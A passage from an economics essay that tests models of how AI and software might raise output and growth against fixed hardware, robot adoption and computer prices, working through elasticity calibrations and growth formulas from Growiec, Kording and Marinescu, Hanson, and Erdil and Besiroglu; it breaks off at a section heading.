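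Only the judgment about implausible variation can therefore distinguish one set of elasticities from another, and it gives little basis for choosing 0.83 over one. If the inputs grow steadily at their average rates, an elasticity of 0.83 moves hardware's share of income from about 42% in 1968 to 46% in 2019, while an elasticity of one holds it at 44%. No one observes hardware's income share directly, so a difference of two percentage points at either end is too small to show whether the elasticity is below one, as most of the theory's predictions require.

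At a value of 0.36, digital software becomes more plentiful relative to cognitive work, and its share of software income falls by about two thirds over the period. On the same assumption of steady growth, labor's share of all income rises from about 53% to 62%. Growiec and his co-authors accept this direction, writing that under partial automation, AI progress and compute currently raise the labor share. But they also list a falling labor share since the 1980s among the facts that a theory of the digital era should explain. Their suggestion that accountants record software income as profit doesn't resolve this conflict, because the calibrated share of digital software is falling too.

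Growiec used the same calibration and contributions in his 2025 slides.

### Letting the tasks within jobs change

The most revealing test drops the assumption that a job's tasks never change. Alexandra Spitz-Oener measured how the mix of tasks within West German occupations changed over four dates, starting in the 1970s. Growiec and his co-authors drew straight lines between her figures, extended the lines beyond her dates, and applied the German changes to American jobs.

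Cognitive work now gains 29 points as a share of labor, instead of 6 in the baseline. Digital software gains 34 points as a share of capital instead of 5, and its contribution to growth rises from 27.9% to 47.4%, or 1.28 points. Physical capital's contribution falls to 12.4%. Physical labor subtracts 4.1% because total manual hours shrink. Cognitive work's contribution stays almost the same at 42.4%. The assumed rate of progress drops from 1.5% to 0.7% a year, since changes in measured inputs explain growth attributed to knowledge in the baseline.

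The gain for digital software contains no new information about capital. The researchers split equipment between hardware and software according to the manual content of the jobs that use it, so when a job becomes more cognitive, more of its equipment counts as software even if the equipment is the same. They also regard the change in tasks as an upper bound, because the linear trends never level off. The true contribution may lie between the two versions, but the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the task scores.

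The elasticity between hardware and software stays at 0.83, and that between cognitive work and digital software rises only to 0.39. Growiec and his co-authors take this as a sign of robustness, but it is a weak one because the averages they match hardly constrain either elasticity.

### Comparison with estimates of capital-labor substitution

There is no independent estimate of the hardware-software elasticity to compare with the 0.83. The closest substitute is the elasticity between capital and labor, which economists have estimated for more than half a century. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their mean was 0.9, but the least precise studies tended to report the largest elasticities, which happens when researchers prefer to publish clear positive results. Correcting for this bias lowered the mean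 to 0.5. Giving more weight to better methods lowered it further to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6.

The 0.83 is close to the uncorrected mean and above that upper bound. Growiec and his co-authors note that it is somewhat higher than the usual estimate of about 0.6. The literature therefore supports their claim of complementarity, if anything more strongly than their own estimate does. The support is indirect, however, because capital and labor each contain both hardware and software.

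Estimates of this kind also depend on assumptions about technology. Antras's *Is the U.S. Aggregate Production Function Cobb-Douglas?* used US data for 1948 to 1998 to show that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are biased toward one when progress is assumed to raise the productivity of both equally. The hardware-software calibration makes a different but equally strong assumption, that all progress improves software at a constant rate. Ruzic (2026), in *The Factor Bias of External Inputs*, attributed past disagreements to the omission of materials, purchased services and imports, which displace labor more than capital. The hardware-software model leaves out those inputs too.

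Studies that separate digital capital from other capital are more relevant to the model, and they pose a problem for the 0.36 estimate. *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* (Jerbashian, 2026) finds that in a panel of European countries, information technology and intellectual property together substitute for labor, while traditional capital complements it. The elasticity between labor and all capital remains below one but has risen over time. An earlier version (Jerbashian, 2022) included the United States, where the same digital capital explained about 80% of the fall in labor's share. *Is Software Eating the World?*, a study of Korean firms, estimates an elasticity of 0.6 between equipment and labor and 1.6 between software and labor.

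In the calibrated model, digital software complements both manual and cognitive work, so a different mix of workers cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from the definition, because a category that includes office equipment should replace people less readily than programs do. The aggregate number could also differ from what happens inside firms because, as Oberfield and Raval point out in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, an economy-wide elasticity combines substitution within plants with shifts of production between them. Even so, the direct estimates fit the falling labor share better than 0.36 does.

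### A sample that ends in 2019

From 1968 to 2019, software consisted mainly of payroll systems, spreadsheets, machine controls and, near the end, narrow forms of machine learning. The data support the modest conclusion that investment in digital and intellectual property capital grew faster than physical capital, while people still supplied most of the instructions. This pattern is consistent with partial automation.

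US data from 1968 to 2019 cannot show how easily software replaces cognitive work once it can write, program and analyze, because no such software was in wide use then. The calibration also uses the same elasticity, 0.36, for 1968 and 2019, so it could not detect a change even within the sample. Growiec and his co-authors forecast faster growth by assuming that this elasticity will eventually rise above one, which the data do not test.

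They noticed that digital software contributed most in the 1970s and from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, and less after that. They speculate that the lull came before a new wave of automation led by AI. In the official accounts, software capital contributed 0.29 percentage points a year to growth in 2021–2024, up from 0.19 in 1997–2021, although productivity growth slowed slightly. Three years are too few to confirm a new wave, and BEA does not attribute the changes to AI.

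## Whether software can replace physical inputs

The claim that AI will replace physical inputs can mean that programs take over human thinking, that better instructions get more out of the same machines, or that AI-directed robots replace human muscle. To see how these differ, suppose a parcel depot has one scheduler, ten vans and ten drivers, and delivers 1,000 parcels a day.

If a program replaces the scheduler and produces the same schedule, the depot saves a salary and still delivers 1,000 parcels. Digital software has replaced human cognitive work, but total software, S, is unchanged.

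If the program also finds better routes, the same ten vans might deliver 1,150 parcels. The software would then save physical inputs, because the depot would otherwise need eleven or twelve vans. But even with the best possible routes, the vans still have to drive through the streets, and each parcel still has to be carried to a door.

Software alone can do only part of a delivery driver's job. A self-driving system can supply the judgment, which is much of the work, but carrying a parcel upstairs is physical labor, so the depot also has to buy a robot. Capital then rises and physical labor falls. Hardware includes both, so if the robot carries as much as the driver did, total hardware is unchanged. Robots can replace human bodies in production, but production still depends on hardware.

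Even expansive accounts of AI's potential depend on building more machines. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) describe an economy in which machines do every valuable task better than people, and growth comes from accumulating compute and robots. They assume that chips will have enough energy and supporting equipment. The rest of this section covers how much software improvements could raise output without more machines, and how quickly robots are taking over physical work.

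### The ceiling when hardware stays fixed

The production function that Growiec and his co-authors calibrated to US data gives an illustrative answer. Hold hardware at its starting level and let s be the amount of software as a multiple of its starting level. Output, also as a multiple, is then

Y = [0.44 + 0.56 × s^θ]^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ

The calibrated θ is −0.2, so σ is about 0.83 and 1/θ is −5. With ten times the software, s^θ is 0.63 and the bracket is 0.793, which gives about 3.2 when raised to the power −5. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of software and other elasticities.

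| Software, multiple of start | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.83 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 15 | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3 | 41 | 2,300 |
| Unlimited | 2.3 | 61 | No limit |

When σ is below one, s^θ shrinks toward zero as software grows, and output approaches 0.44^(1/θ), which is a_X, the maximum output per unit of hardware relative to the starting level.

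At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = s^0.56. Every tenfold increase in software multiplies output by 3.6, because software's share of income stays at 56% however plentiful software becomes. At σ = 0.83 that share falls to 45% after a tenfold increase in software and 34% after a hundredfold increase. An extra 1% of software then adds only 0.34% to output, down from 0.56% at the start.

Taken literally, σ = 1 means that ten vans could deliver any number of parcels with good enough routing software. That can't be true, so there must be some ceiling. But this argument only concerns extreme amounts of software. An economy could behave as if σ were one through a hundredfold increase in software and reach the ceiling much later.

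The ceiling also depends heavily on σ. It is 3.4 when σ is 0.6, 61 at the calibrated value and about 1,600 when σ is 0.9. Even rounding the calibrated value to exactly 0.83 lowers the ceiling from 61 to 55. The US data barely distinguish 0.83 from one, so they cannot show whether the ceiling is low or high. In addition, the weight of 0.44 is an average for 1968 to 2019. If hardware's share of income had reached about 46% by 2019, as the same function implies when the inputs grow steadily, the ceiling measured from that year is a little under 50.

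If the elasticity of substitution between software and hardware (σ) is 0.5, output starts at 44% of its ceiling, so fixed hardware would limit growth almost immediately. If σ is 0.83, output starts below 2% of its ceiling, and reaching half the ceiling takes about 46,000 times the initial amount of software.

All these multiples are for software as a whole, including human thought. If some essential thinking still requires people, as the calibration assumes it did in the past, unlimited digital software alone would raise output by only about 12%.

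As software multiplied, firms would want to spend more on hardware, because additional machines would become more valuable. At the starting point, with σ at 0.83, doubling software raises output by 46% and doubling hardware by 34%. After a tenfold increase in software, the figures are 35% and 45%. After a hundredfold increase, they are 25% and 57%.

### What better instructions have saved

Software saves physical inputs, in some cases by a large amount. The clearest case is the computing needed for AI. *Hardware and software* cites an estimate that since 2012, better methods have halved, about every eight months, the compute a language model needs for a given level of performance. At that pace, a job that once took 64 chips would take one chip after four years. Few other physical inputs have seen savings this large.

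That paper also estimates that the compute used to train language models doubled about every six months over the same period. The software savings made each chip more useful, and companies bought more chips, as the formula predicts when software becomes plentiful but hardware does not.

Savings in physical processes are usually smaller when measured against the whole process. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in 2016 that a machine-learning system had cut the energy a Google data center used for cooling by 40%. Cooling was only part of the overhead, which fell by 15% in total, and the servers drew as much power as before. Overhead at Google's data centers then averaged about 12% of the energy the servers used, so the saving amounts to less than 2% of a typical site's electricity.

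Software can also reduce laboratory work. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT searched for new antibiotics by testing 2,335 molecules in the laboratory, training a neural network on the results, and using it to rank more than 107 million other molecules. They then tested 23 of these, and eight stopped bacteria from growing. No laboratory would have tested all 107 million, so that figure overstates the work saved, but eight active molecules in 23 tests is a high success rate.

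Training the network for the search still required more than 2,300 physical experiments. Software removed most of the work from one step but did not speed up the slower ones. A molecule that works in a dish has to go through animal tests and clinical trials before it becomes a medicine, and better ranking does not shorten the time patients take to respond.

These examples show that the savings are real but provide little evidence about σ for the whole economy. Each covers a single process, often one that engineers chose because it had waste to remove. Estimating σ for the whole economy would require following many processes over a long time, including those where better instructions changed nothing.

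### A model with an intelligence sector and a physical sector

University of Pennsylvania neuroscientist Konrad Kording and economist Ioana Marinescu model the same constraint in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They call the ceiling intelligence saturation, and argue that AI specialists and economists disagree about AI's effects mainly because the two groups assume different elasticities. Kording gave Penn Today the example of restacking a table of books by hand. A more intelligent person would probably finish sooner, but moving the books still takes a certain minimum time.

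Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* divides the economy by where work can happen. The intelligence sector covers everything people can do remotely, purely by processing information. The physical sector covers the rest, including cognitive work that requires someone's presence. Growiec's model treats a surgeon's judgment as software, whereas this division puts the whole operation in the physical sector, along with teaching in a classroom and arguing a case in court.

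Each sector combines people with capital, which is buildings and machines in the physical sector and AI in the intelligence sector. The products of the two sectors are then combined into total output using the same formula that combines hardware and software, with a weight τ on the physical sector.

Kording and Marinescu set σ at 0.6, though nobody has measured it for these two sectors. They took the value from Oberfield and Raval's estimates of capital-labor substitution in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like the physical input and labor more like the intelligence input. Within the intelligence sector, they set the elasticity between tasks at 2.2, so AI replaces people there fairly easily. The sector also has slightly diminishing returns, so doubling AI capital slightly less than doubles the sector's output, even when AI does everything.

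Their baseline numbers imply a low limit on output. Once AI does all the intelligence tasks and everyone works in the physical sector, ten times the AI capital multiplies total output by about 2.2, a hundred times by 2.9, and an unlimited amount by 3.2. Physical capital stays fixed, as in the earlier calculation.

Kording and Marinescu define AI capital as computing power multiplied by how fully firms use it and how efficient the algorithms are. Part of its growth therefore comes from new chips, which Growiec's model counts as hardware. An economy can have saturated intelligence in Kording and Marinescu's sense while investing heavily in data center equipment, because their ceiling depends on the supply of machines and people outside data centers.

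#### Wages and the choice of weights

In the model, workers move into physical work as AI takes over intelligence tasks. Their growing numbers there push wages down, while plentiful AI makes each of them more productive and pushes wages up. In the baseline, which holds the amount of AI and physical capital fixed, wages first rise and then fall. If AI capital also doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off.

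Kording and Marinescu write that they set τ at 0.20 and chose the weight on physical capital to illustrate a path on which wages rise and then fall. With τ at 0.35, wages rise all the way, so the fall is not a firm prediction. Doubling physical capital makes the early rise steeper and the peak higher, because workers who move into the physical sector have more equipment to use.

They also run a case with σ at 1.33, in which virtual products are good substitutes for physical ones. With AI doubling every two years, wages fall before automation of the intelligence sector is complete, then recover slowly and keep growing without saturating. In the earlier formula with a hardware weight of 0.44, the same elasticity means that ten times the software produces about 4.3 times the output, and a thousand times the software produces about 166 times. Whether software can make up for fixed hardware therefore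 depends mostly on whether σ is above or below one.

#### Evidence for saturation

Most of the evidence Kording and Marinescu give for their choice would also fit an elasticity of one. For example, they point out that information technology added no more than about one percentage point a year to growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although computers were improving at the pace of Moore's law. But an input that earns 5% of income and grows by 20% a year contributes one point whether or not its returns are saturating, so the small contribution may only reflect information technology's small share of income.

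They also cite early studies of chatbots. Danish workers who used them saved about 3% of their time. In a US survey from August and November 2024, users reported saving 5.4%, or 1.4% when averaged across all workers. These small gains reflect limited use of early tools, so they are poor evidence for saturation, which is a claim about what happens when intelligence is abundant. They also acknowledge that training, investment and institutional inertia slow adoption.

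The comparison of individuals is even weaker. Among the top 3% of earners, those who earn more score slightly lower on cognitive tests, and a study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low. These findings concern competition between people and the limits of tests, so they don't measure how much more a factory produces with better instructions.

The strongest support for the model is still the reasoning behind it. A car plant can use smarter controllers to waste less metal and run faster, but the speed of its presses, safety rules and the balance of the line limit the gain. Most activities that end in a physical product have a similar limit, although some are closer to it than others and nobody has measured the gap across the economy.

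### How far robots handle physical work

If the physical sector limits output, it matters whether machines can expand that sector without more people. The two models make opposite assumptions about this. Growiec's baseline treats machines and people as perfect substitutes in physical work, whereas Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution between physical capital and physical labor at 0.6. With their numbers, if everyone did physical work, unlimited machinery could raise the physical sector's output just under fivefold, because human labor would then be the scarce input.

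Robots are spreading steadily, mostly in factories. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reports 5 million working industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, up 11%. If the total kept growing by 9% a year, it would double in about eight years.

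That is fast for equipment, given that capital input in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. But it is slow compared with AI, where the price of a given task, such as generating a text, has been halving about every six months, according to an estimate that Kording and Marinescu cite. Yearly robot installations were lower as recently as 2024, at 542,000. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that the federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, a moderate growth rate of about 7% a year.

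These robots do a narrow range of work. The same article reports that 59% of new industrial robots went to handling materials and tending machines, and 16% to welding and soldering. In most of these jobs, engineers arrange the workplace around the robot, so that parts arrive in the same position each time. Three quarters of new robots therefore do work that gives little evidence of whether a machine can repair an old house or lift a patient. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) reports that the world average has risen to 152 robots per 10,000 factory employees, or about one for every 66 employees. Singapore has 873 per 10,000 and Germany 469, so many countries could install several times as many robots without the robots needing any new capability.

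Shipments of robots for use outside factories are growing faster, from a smaller base. According to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026), shipments of professional service robots rose by 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000. Nearly half were for moving goods, which is typically easier than handling objects of many shapes or working among people at home.

Humanoid robots, designed for places built for people, are the most direct test of whether robots can do general physical labor. Sales were small in 2025, at about 7,000 for industrial and professional use, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian article that draws on the federation's reports. Some of those machines collected training data for AI models instead of doing production work, and carmakers testing humanoids usually had fewer than ten each.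 The article also cites a Bank of America forecast of 90,000 deliveries in 2026 and 1.2 million robots by 2030. The 2025 figures are secondhand and cannot confirm growth on that scale.

Robot prices have fallen more slowly than computing prices. Kording and Marinescu cite an estimate that the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, after inflation. The decline averaged about 5% a year and was slowing. The estimate comes from an investment firm's 2021 analysis, so the figures for the last few years were forecasts.

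Robot counts don't capture one way software could speed up this process. If a better program lets an existing arm pack boxes as well as weld, machines can do a wider range of physical tasks with no change in the number or price of robots. In Growiec's model this is better software, although it also makes buying more arms worthwhile. Better programs could make robots useful in workplaces that are too varied for them now, but the mix of jobs in the 2025 figures gives little sign that this had happened on a large scale.

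### A shift toward services that need little hardware

A common reply is that the physical limit matters less as economies grow richer. People can only eat so much and drive so many cars, so they may spend extra income on software, entertainment, advice and other services that need few machines. Growth could then continue with little additional hardware.

If such a shift lowered hardware's weight from 0.44 to 0.2, the formula's ceiling would rise from 61 to about 3,100 at σ = 0.83, but only from 2.3 to 5 at σ = 0.5. Lighter products therefore help much more when the two inputs are fairly good substitutes.

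However, an economy-wide elasticity already includes changes in what people buy, so adding this shift to it would count the shift twice. If cheaper software draws spending toward software-heavy products, σ is higher because of it. The reply therefore amounts to a prediction that σ will be higher than past estimates suggest, possibly above one.

Spending shares offer a test of that prediction. Suppose the price of a virtual service falls to a tenth of what it was. If people buy eight times as much, they spend less on it than before, and more of their money goes to rent, meals and repairs. Its share of spending grows only if they buy more than ten times as much. As with income shares in production, a rising share suggests that the service is a substitute for products that still need hardware, and a falling share suggests that it is a complement. If it is a complement, those products limit growth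 in total output.

Evidence from spending is mixed. In the US data used in *Hardware and software*, the price of physical capital rose rapidly from 1968 to 2019 while the price of digital software stayed roughly constant, yet software's share of the value of capital grew. That is what we would expect if the two were substitutes, which favors the reply. But the data separate the two kinds of capital only roughly, and they cover what firms own, not what households buy.

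Research on employment also suggests that AI and physical work are not strong complements. If they were, workers should be moving toward jobs with little exposure to AI, such as preparing and serving food. Kording and Marinescu discuss estimates by Hampole and colleagues which imply that these jobs are instead losing share of employment, because firms that do not use AI grow less. The shift is small and recent, and growth at the firms that adopt AI may have other causes.

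The pandemic was a harsher test of replacing physical presence with virtual services. Students' performance fell during school closures, and districts that taught remotely did significantly worse than others. This shows that products that seem to be purely information, such as lessons, can depend on a classroom and a teacher who is physically present. But families were under many other strains and schools had to improvise, so the results don't rule out success with well-designed virtual teaching.

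Many services also use a lot of hardware in this model's broad sense, which includes the human body. Haircuts, nursing, hotels and restaurants need hands, buildings and equipment. About 30% of US workers have jobs that require the use of feet or legs, according to a 2023 survey that Kording and Marinescu use to set the size of the physical workforce. Manual occupations employ 44% of workers. An economy can therefore move from goods to services and still depend on physical work. The reply holds only for services that people can receive through a screen, which still need chips.

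Growiec and his co-authors go further in *Hardware and software*. They argue from thermodynamics that an essential fraction of GDP must be material output, at least enough to maintain people and machines. This rules out an economy with no hardware, but it allows material output to stay constant while the value of everything else keeps growing, since an essential good such as food could still take a shrinking share of spending.

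Technology could raise the elasticity. Video calls replace some business trips, and if virtual experiences come to replace more travel, shopping and socializing, σ could rise from below one to above one. Kording and Marinescu recognize this possibility and point out that better virtual substitutes raise output but lower wages late in the automation of intelligence tasks, when most people have moved into physical work. Among other policies, they suggest taxing virtual substitutes for physical goods and in-person services while automation continues, which would protect those wages but reduce growth somewhat.

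## How fast an economy grows when software can do every task

The ceilings calculated so far apply to a fixed amount of hardware, but an economy that reinvests part of its output keeps adding machines, so its growth depends on how fast it can build them. *What will drive global economic growth in the digital age?* (Growiec, 2023) examines the case in which machines eventually perform every essential task in production or research. In that case, accumulating programmable hardware replaces research as the main source of growth.

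### Why growth settles at a constant rate

Under full automation, investment makes capital K grow faster than the number of workers N, so people eventually supply a negligible part of both hardware and software. Hardware is then about α_K × K and software about A × ψ × χ × K. Software keeps growing faster than hardware because knowledge (A) can grow without limit.

Hardware becomes the scarce input, and output per unit of capital climbs toward a_X × α_K, the most that a unit of capital can produce with perfect instructions. Capital itself grows at the rate s × Y/K − δ, the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. Once Y/K stops rising, output and capital grow together at

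g = s × a_X × α_K − δ

In a hypothetical automated workshop, 100 machines following the best possible instructions can make 120 machines' worth of goods a year. The owners reinvest a quarter of the output, which adds 30 machines, and five old ones wear out, so the stock grows by 25% a year. Since no better instructions exist, output per machine can't rise, and growth stays at 25%.

The growth rate rises while better software still gets more output from each machine, and it levels off as output per machine (Y/K) nears its maximum. Explosive growth would require Y/K to rise without limit, which could happen if hardware kept improving too.

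As in the AK case, a higher saving rate raises growth permanently. Growth can also fail to start. If 100 machines could make only 15 machines' worth of goods, investing a quarter of that would not replace the five machines that wear out.

### Putting numbers into the formula

*Hardware and software* predicts that full automation would speed up growth about tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. The paper gets this range by assuming that output will eventually grow as fast as compute, and that compute will keep to Moore's law, which it puts at 20–30% a year. Moore's law is usually stated as a doubling every two years, which is 41% a year, so the paper's figure for compute growth is a rough one.

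In the model, a unit of saved output always buys the same quantity of machines, so the formula above gives the growth rate of compute. The equations do not require compute to follow Moore's law.

Suppose that the economy saves 25% of output, produces 0.33 units of output a year per unit of capital, and loses 5% of its capital to wear. Capital then grows by 3.25% a year, fairly close to the 2.8% in the US series for 1968–2019. The calibration to those data supplies the other two numbers. Capital provided 55% of hardware at the midpoint of the sample, so once physical labor is negligible, each unit of capital comes with 0.55 times as much hardware as it did then. Unlimited software multiplies output per unit of hardware by the ceiling worked out earlier, 0.44^(1/θ), with θ = (σ − 1)/σ. The long-run growth rate is

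g = 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.55 × 0.44^(1/θ) − 0.05

At σ = 0.5, the last factor is 2.27 and growth is 5.3% a year. At the calibrated σ of 0.83, the factor is 60.6 and growth is about 270% a year, so output doubles every three months. The table also gives growth rates for other elasticities and for earlier points, when software per unit of capital is only 10 or 100 times its 1968–2019 average.

| σ | Growth at 10 times the software | Growth at 100 times | Growth with unlimited software | Yearly output per unit of capital, unlimited software |
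|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 7.1% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 18% | 26% | 1.2 |
| 0.83 | 14% | 38% | 270% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 53% | 7,300% | 294 |

These figures illustrate how the formula behaves and are not forecasts. At σ = 0.83, a machine would produce output equal to its own cost about every five weeks. At 0.9, it would do so in little more than a day. Long before growth became that fast, it would be limited by the time needed to build and install machines, which the formula leaves out.

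With these inputs, growth of 20–30% a year requires an elasticity σ between about 0.68 and 0.71. The US data are not precise enough to show whether σ falls in that range. The usual estimate of 0.6 for capital and labor gives growth of about 10%, and the corrected estimate of 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues gives 1.5%, which is below US growth since 1968. The model therefore produces the order-of-magnitude jump only if the elasticity is high enough.

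The middle columns are more informative than the long-run rate. When software per unit of capital is ten times its past average, growth is between about 5% and 16% for every elasticity from 0.5 to 0.9. Growth rates differ enormously across elasticities only after software has become thousands or millions of times more plentiful. In the model, that increase comes mainly from knowledge. A tenfold rise takes about 155 years if knowledge grows by 1.5% a year, as the calibration assumes, and less than 17 years if it grows by 15%. An economy with σ at 0.83 could spend centuries below its long-run growth rate unless research sped up.

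The 5% depreciation rate is also low for a fully automated economy, where compute would be a major part of capital. It suits an economy whose capital is mostly buildings and ordinary equipment. If half of all capital were computers and half were structures, the average depreciation rate would be 17% at the rates in the US series, and a 25% saving rate would not even cover depreciation at σ = 0.5 or 0.6. Part of the 31.5% rate for computers reflects competition from better models rather than physical wear, so that rate would fall if chips stopped improving.

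### Automating production, research or both

Machines might fully automate production before research, or the reverse. The table shows the long-run outcome in each case, assuming a constant population and φ = 1, where φ is the exponent on existing knowledge in research. "Hardware rate" means s × a_X × α_K − δ. The middle column assumes that research requires only thinking, and the last column assumes that it also requires laboratories and other equipment.

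| What machines can do in full | Research without equipment | Research with equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither production nor research | Constant growth, set by the number of researchers | Constant growth, set by researchers and equipment together |
| Production only | Hardware rate | Hardware rate |
| Research only | Hardware rate | Constant growth below the hardware rate |
| Production and research | Hardware rate | Hardware rate |

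When people remain essential everywhere, output grows with knowledge, as in Romer's model. Equipment helps because it accumulates alongside knowledge, so a research staff of constant size has more and more to work with. *Hardware and software* predicts that growth in this case will continue at about 2–3% a year or slightly more. If φ is below one, growth slows toward zero, which the paper calls secular stagnation.

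When machines can do all production but people still do the research, knowledge may advance slowly, but it advances without limit. Every new idea improves the instructions on every chip. Economic growth eventually reaches the hardware rate, though this may take a very long time.

Automating research alone gives the same long-run growth rate, even though production still needs people and their number is fixed. In the model, knowledge multiplies human thinking, and automated research, which expands with compute, makes knowledge grow faster than capital. A fixed number of people can then direct an ever larger stock of machines, because each person works with better instructions. Hardware becomes scarce, just as it does when machines supply the instructions directly.

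If 100 people must plan all of a country's production, and research makes each person's planning a thousand times more effective, they can direct a thousand times as many factories. This depends on the kind of work that people keep. Better methods can let a planner handle more factories, but they do much less for an inspector who must visit every site in person. The model leaves out such weak links.

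The result is also weaker if research needs laboratory equipment that new ideas do not make more productive. Discoveries then cannot grow faster than the stock of equipment, so knowledge and capital grow at the same rate. Human-directed software never becomes plentiful relative to machines, and growth settles below the hardware rate. Growiec's conclusion that automating either production or research is enough still holds if new ideas also improve the equipment, as in the research equation he uses in some other work.

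Automating research as well as goods production leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, because saving and output per machine still determine it. The economy reaches that rate sooner because knowledge grows faster.

### Growth from falling computer prices

The model so far holds the price of machines constant. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Robin Hanson built a simpler model around the falling price of computers. Output depends on labor, ordinary computers and all other capital, with exponents of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. The exponents add to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson chose these diminishing returns to keep his growth estimates conservative.

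At first only people can supply labor. Once computers are cheap enough, investors also buy machines that do the same jobs as people, and the labor exponent moves from the slowly growing human population to the inputs bought at computer prices. The growth rate before and after is

g = (technology growth + e_H × population growth + e_C × rate of computer price decline) / (1 − 0.5 − e_C)

Here e_H is the exponent on labor that only people supply, and e_C is the exponent on everything bought at computer prices. With the change, e_H falls from 0.25 to 0 and e_C rises from 0.02 to 0.27. Hanson assumed technology growth of 1% a year, population growth of 1.5%, and computer prices that halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. Output grows 4.3% a year before the change, doubling every 16 years, and 45% a year afterward, doubling every 18 months.

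Almost all of the jump depends on falling computer prices. If those prices were constant, the same formula would give growth of 2.9% before the change and 4.3% afterward, so automation alone would raise growth by about half. Automation produces a tenfold rise in Hanson's example because it makes the whole economy depend on an input whose price falls by a third every year.

The result also changes sharply with the exponents. Raising them all by 20% shortens the doubling time after the change to less than six months. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, cutting the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate. For this reason, Hanson preferred his first version as the more cautious one.

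He also considered jobs that customers want a person to do, such as waiting tables where a human waiter confers status. If such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05 in his formula, output grows about 31% a year, doubling every 27 months. These jobs slow growth only a little because the formula has an elasticity of substitution of one where it combines human and machine labor, so a small human contribution never caps output.

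Hanson's model leaves out practical obstacles to investment by assuming that capital never wears out and that new machines appear as soon as investors order them. It does include one reason to delay buying, because the same computer costs about 30% less a year later. A machine is therefore worth buying now only if its earnings over the year cover both the interest on its price and its loss in value.

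Wages differ between the models because of machine prices. In Hanson's model, a person who competes with a machine earns no more than the machine costs to use, so wages fall as fast as computer prices. *Hardware and software* predicts constant wages and rapidly growing output if people and machines are perfect substitutes and markets are competitive. In either case, people could still become richer by owning capital.

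### An economy that invests in digital workers

Erdil and Besiroglu use a more conventional production function, Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, with A held constant. L includes human workers and AI systems that can replace them. Investment buys machines at one price and digital workers at a cost of c dollars each. Both inputs then grow through saving, as in the AK case, and growth settles at a constant rate that rises with the saving rate s and falls with c. In this model, growth exceeds 30% a year if

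c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Since growth is proportional to the saving rate s and to c^(−0.7), where c is the cost of a digital worker in dollars, the condition implies a growth rate of 0.30 × s × (150,000/c)^0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at $15,000 by combining the price of data-center chips with an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20%, ordinary for a Western country, yields a constant growth rate of almost exactly 30%. This reaches their threshold for explosive growth, but growth does not accelerate.

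The cost per worker decides the outcome. The table applies the formula to other costs, keeping the saving rate at 20% and ignoring depreciation.

| What the digital worker's cost includes | Cost | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips ten times cheaper than in the central estimate | $1,500 | 151% |
| Central estimate, computing only | $15,000 | 30% |
| Computing plus a $20,000 robot | $35,000 | 17% |
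| Computing plus a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 7% |
| Computing, if the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second | $150,000 | 6% |

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they leave out robots and that the high brain estimate makes explosive growth unlikely at current prices. They put industrial robots at around $100,000 each, while Kording and Marinescu cite an average 2025 robot price of $20,000. Digital workers without bodies could do only part of the work that the model assigns to labor, so computing costs alone understate the cost of a full replacement.

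The figures behind the $15,000 also suggest a higher starting cost. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a chip that costs $30,000, uses $30,000 of energy over three years, and runs 40% of the time at 4 × 10^15 calculations a second. That is enough for 1.6 digital workers, so each costs $37,500 over the three years, or $12,500 a year. The $15,000 is close to the yearly cost, but the equation for the stock of workers should use the full cost of adding one. At $37,500, growth is about 16%.

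A chip that lasts three years loses about a third of its value a year, but the central calculation treats depreciation as negligible. Erdil and Besiroglu note that with depreciation of around 30%, the saving rate would have to double from 20% to 40%, a rate some East Asian countries have reached.

Cheaper chips work strongly in the other direction. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years. At that pace, the cost per worker would fall from $37,500 to $15,000 in a little over three years. If AI that can replace people is another ten or twenty years away, computation could be 16 to 256 times cheaper by then. They also expect AI systems to do more than a person with the same computing power, because developers can pick the best system and copy it.

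Growth estimates depend more on how computer prices change than on the choice of model. Hanson gets 45% growth because computers become cheaper every year. Erdil and Besiroglu get 30% at a fixed computer price, and much more after years of price declines. The hardware-software model assumes machines never get cheaper, so it reaches 20–30% only with a favorable elasticity.

### Objections about investment and demand

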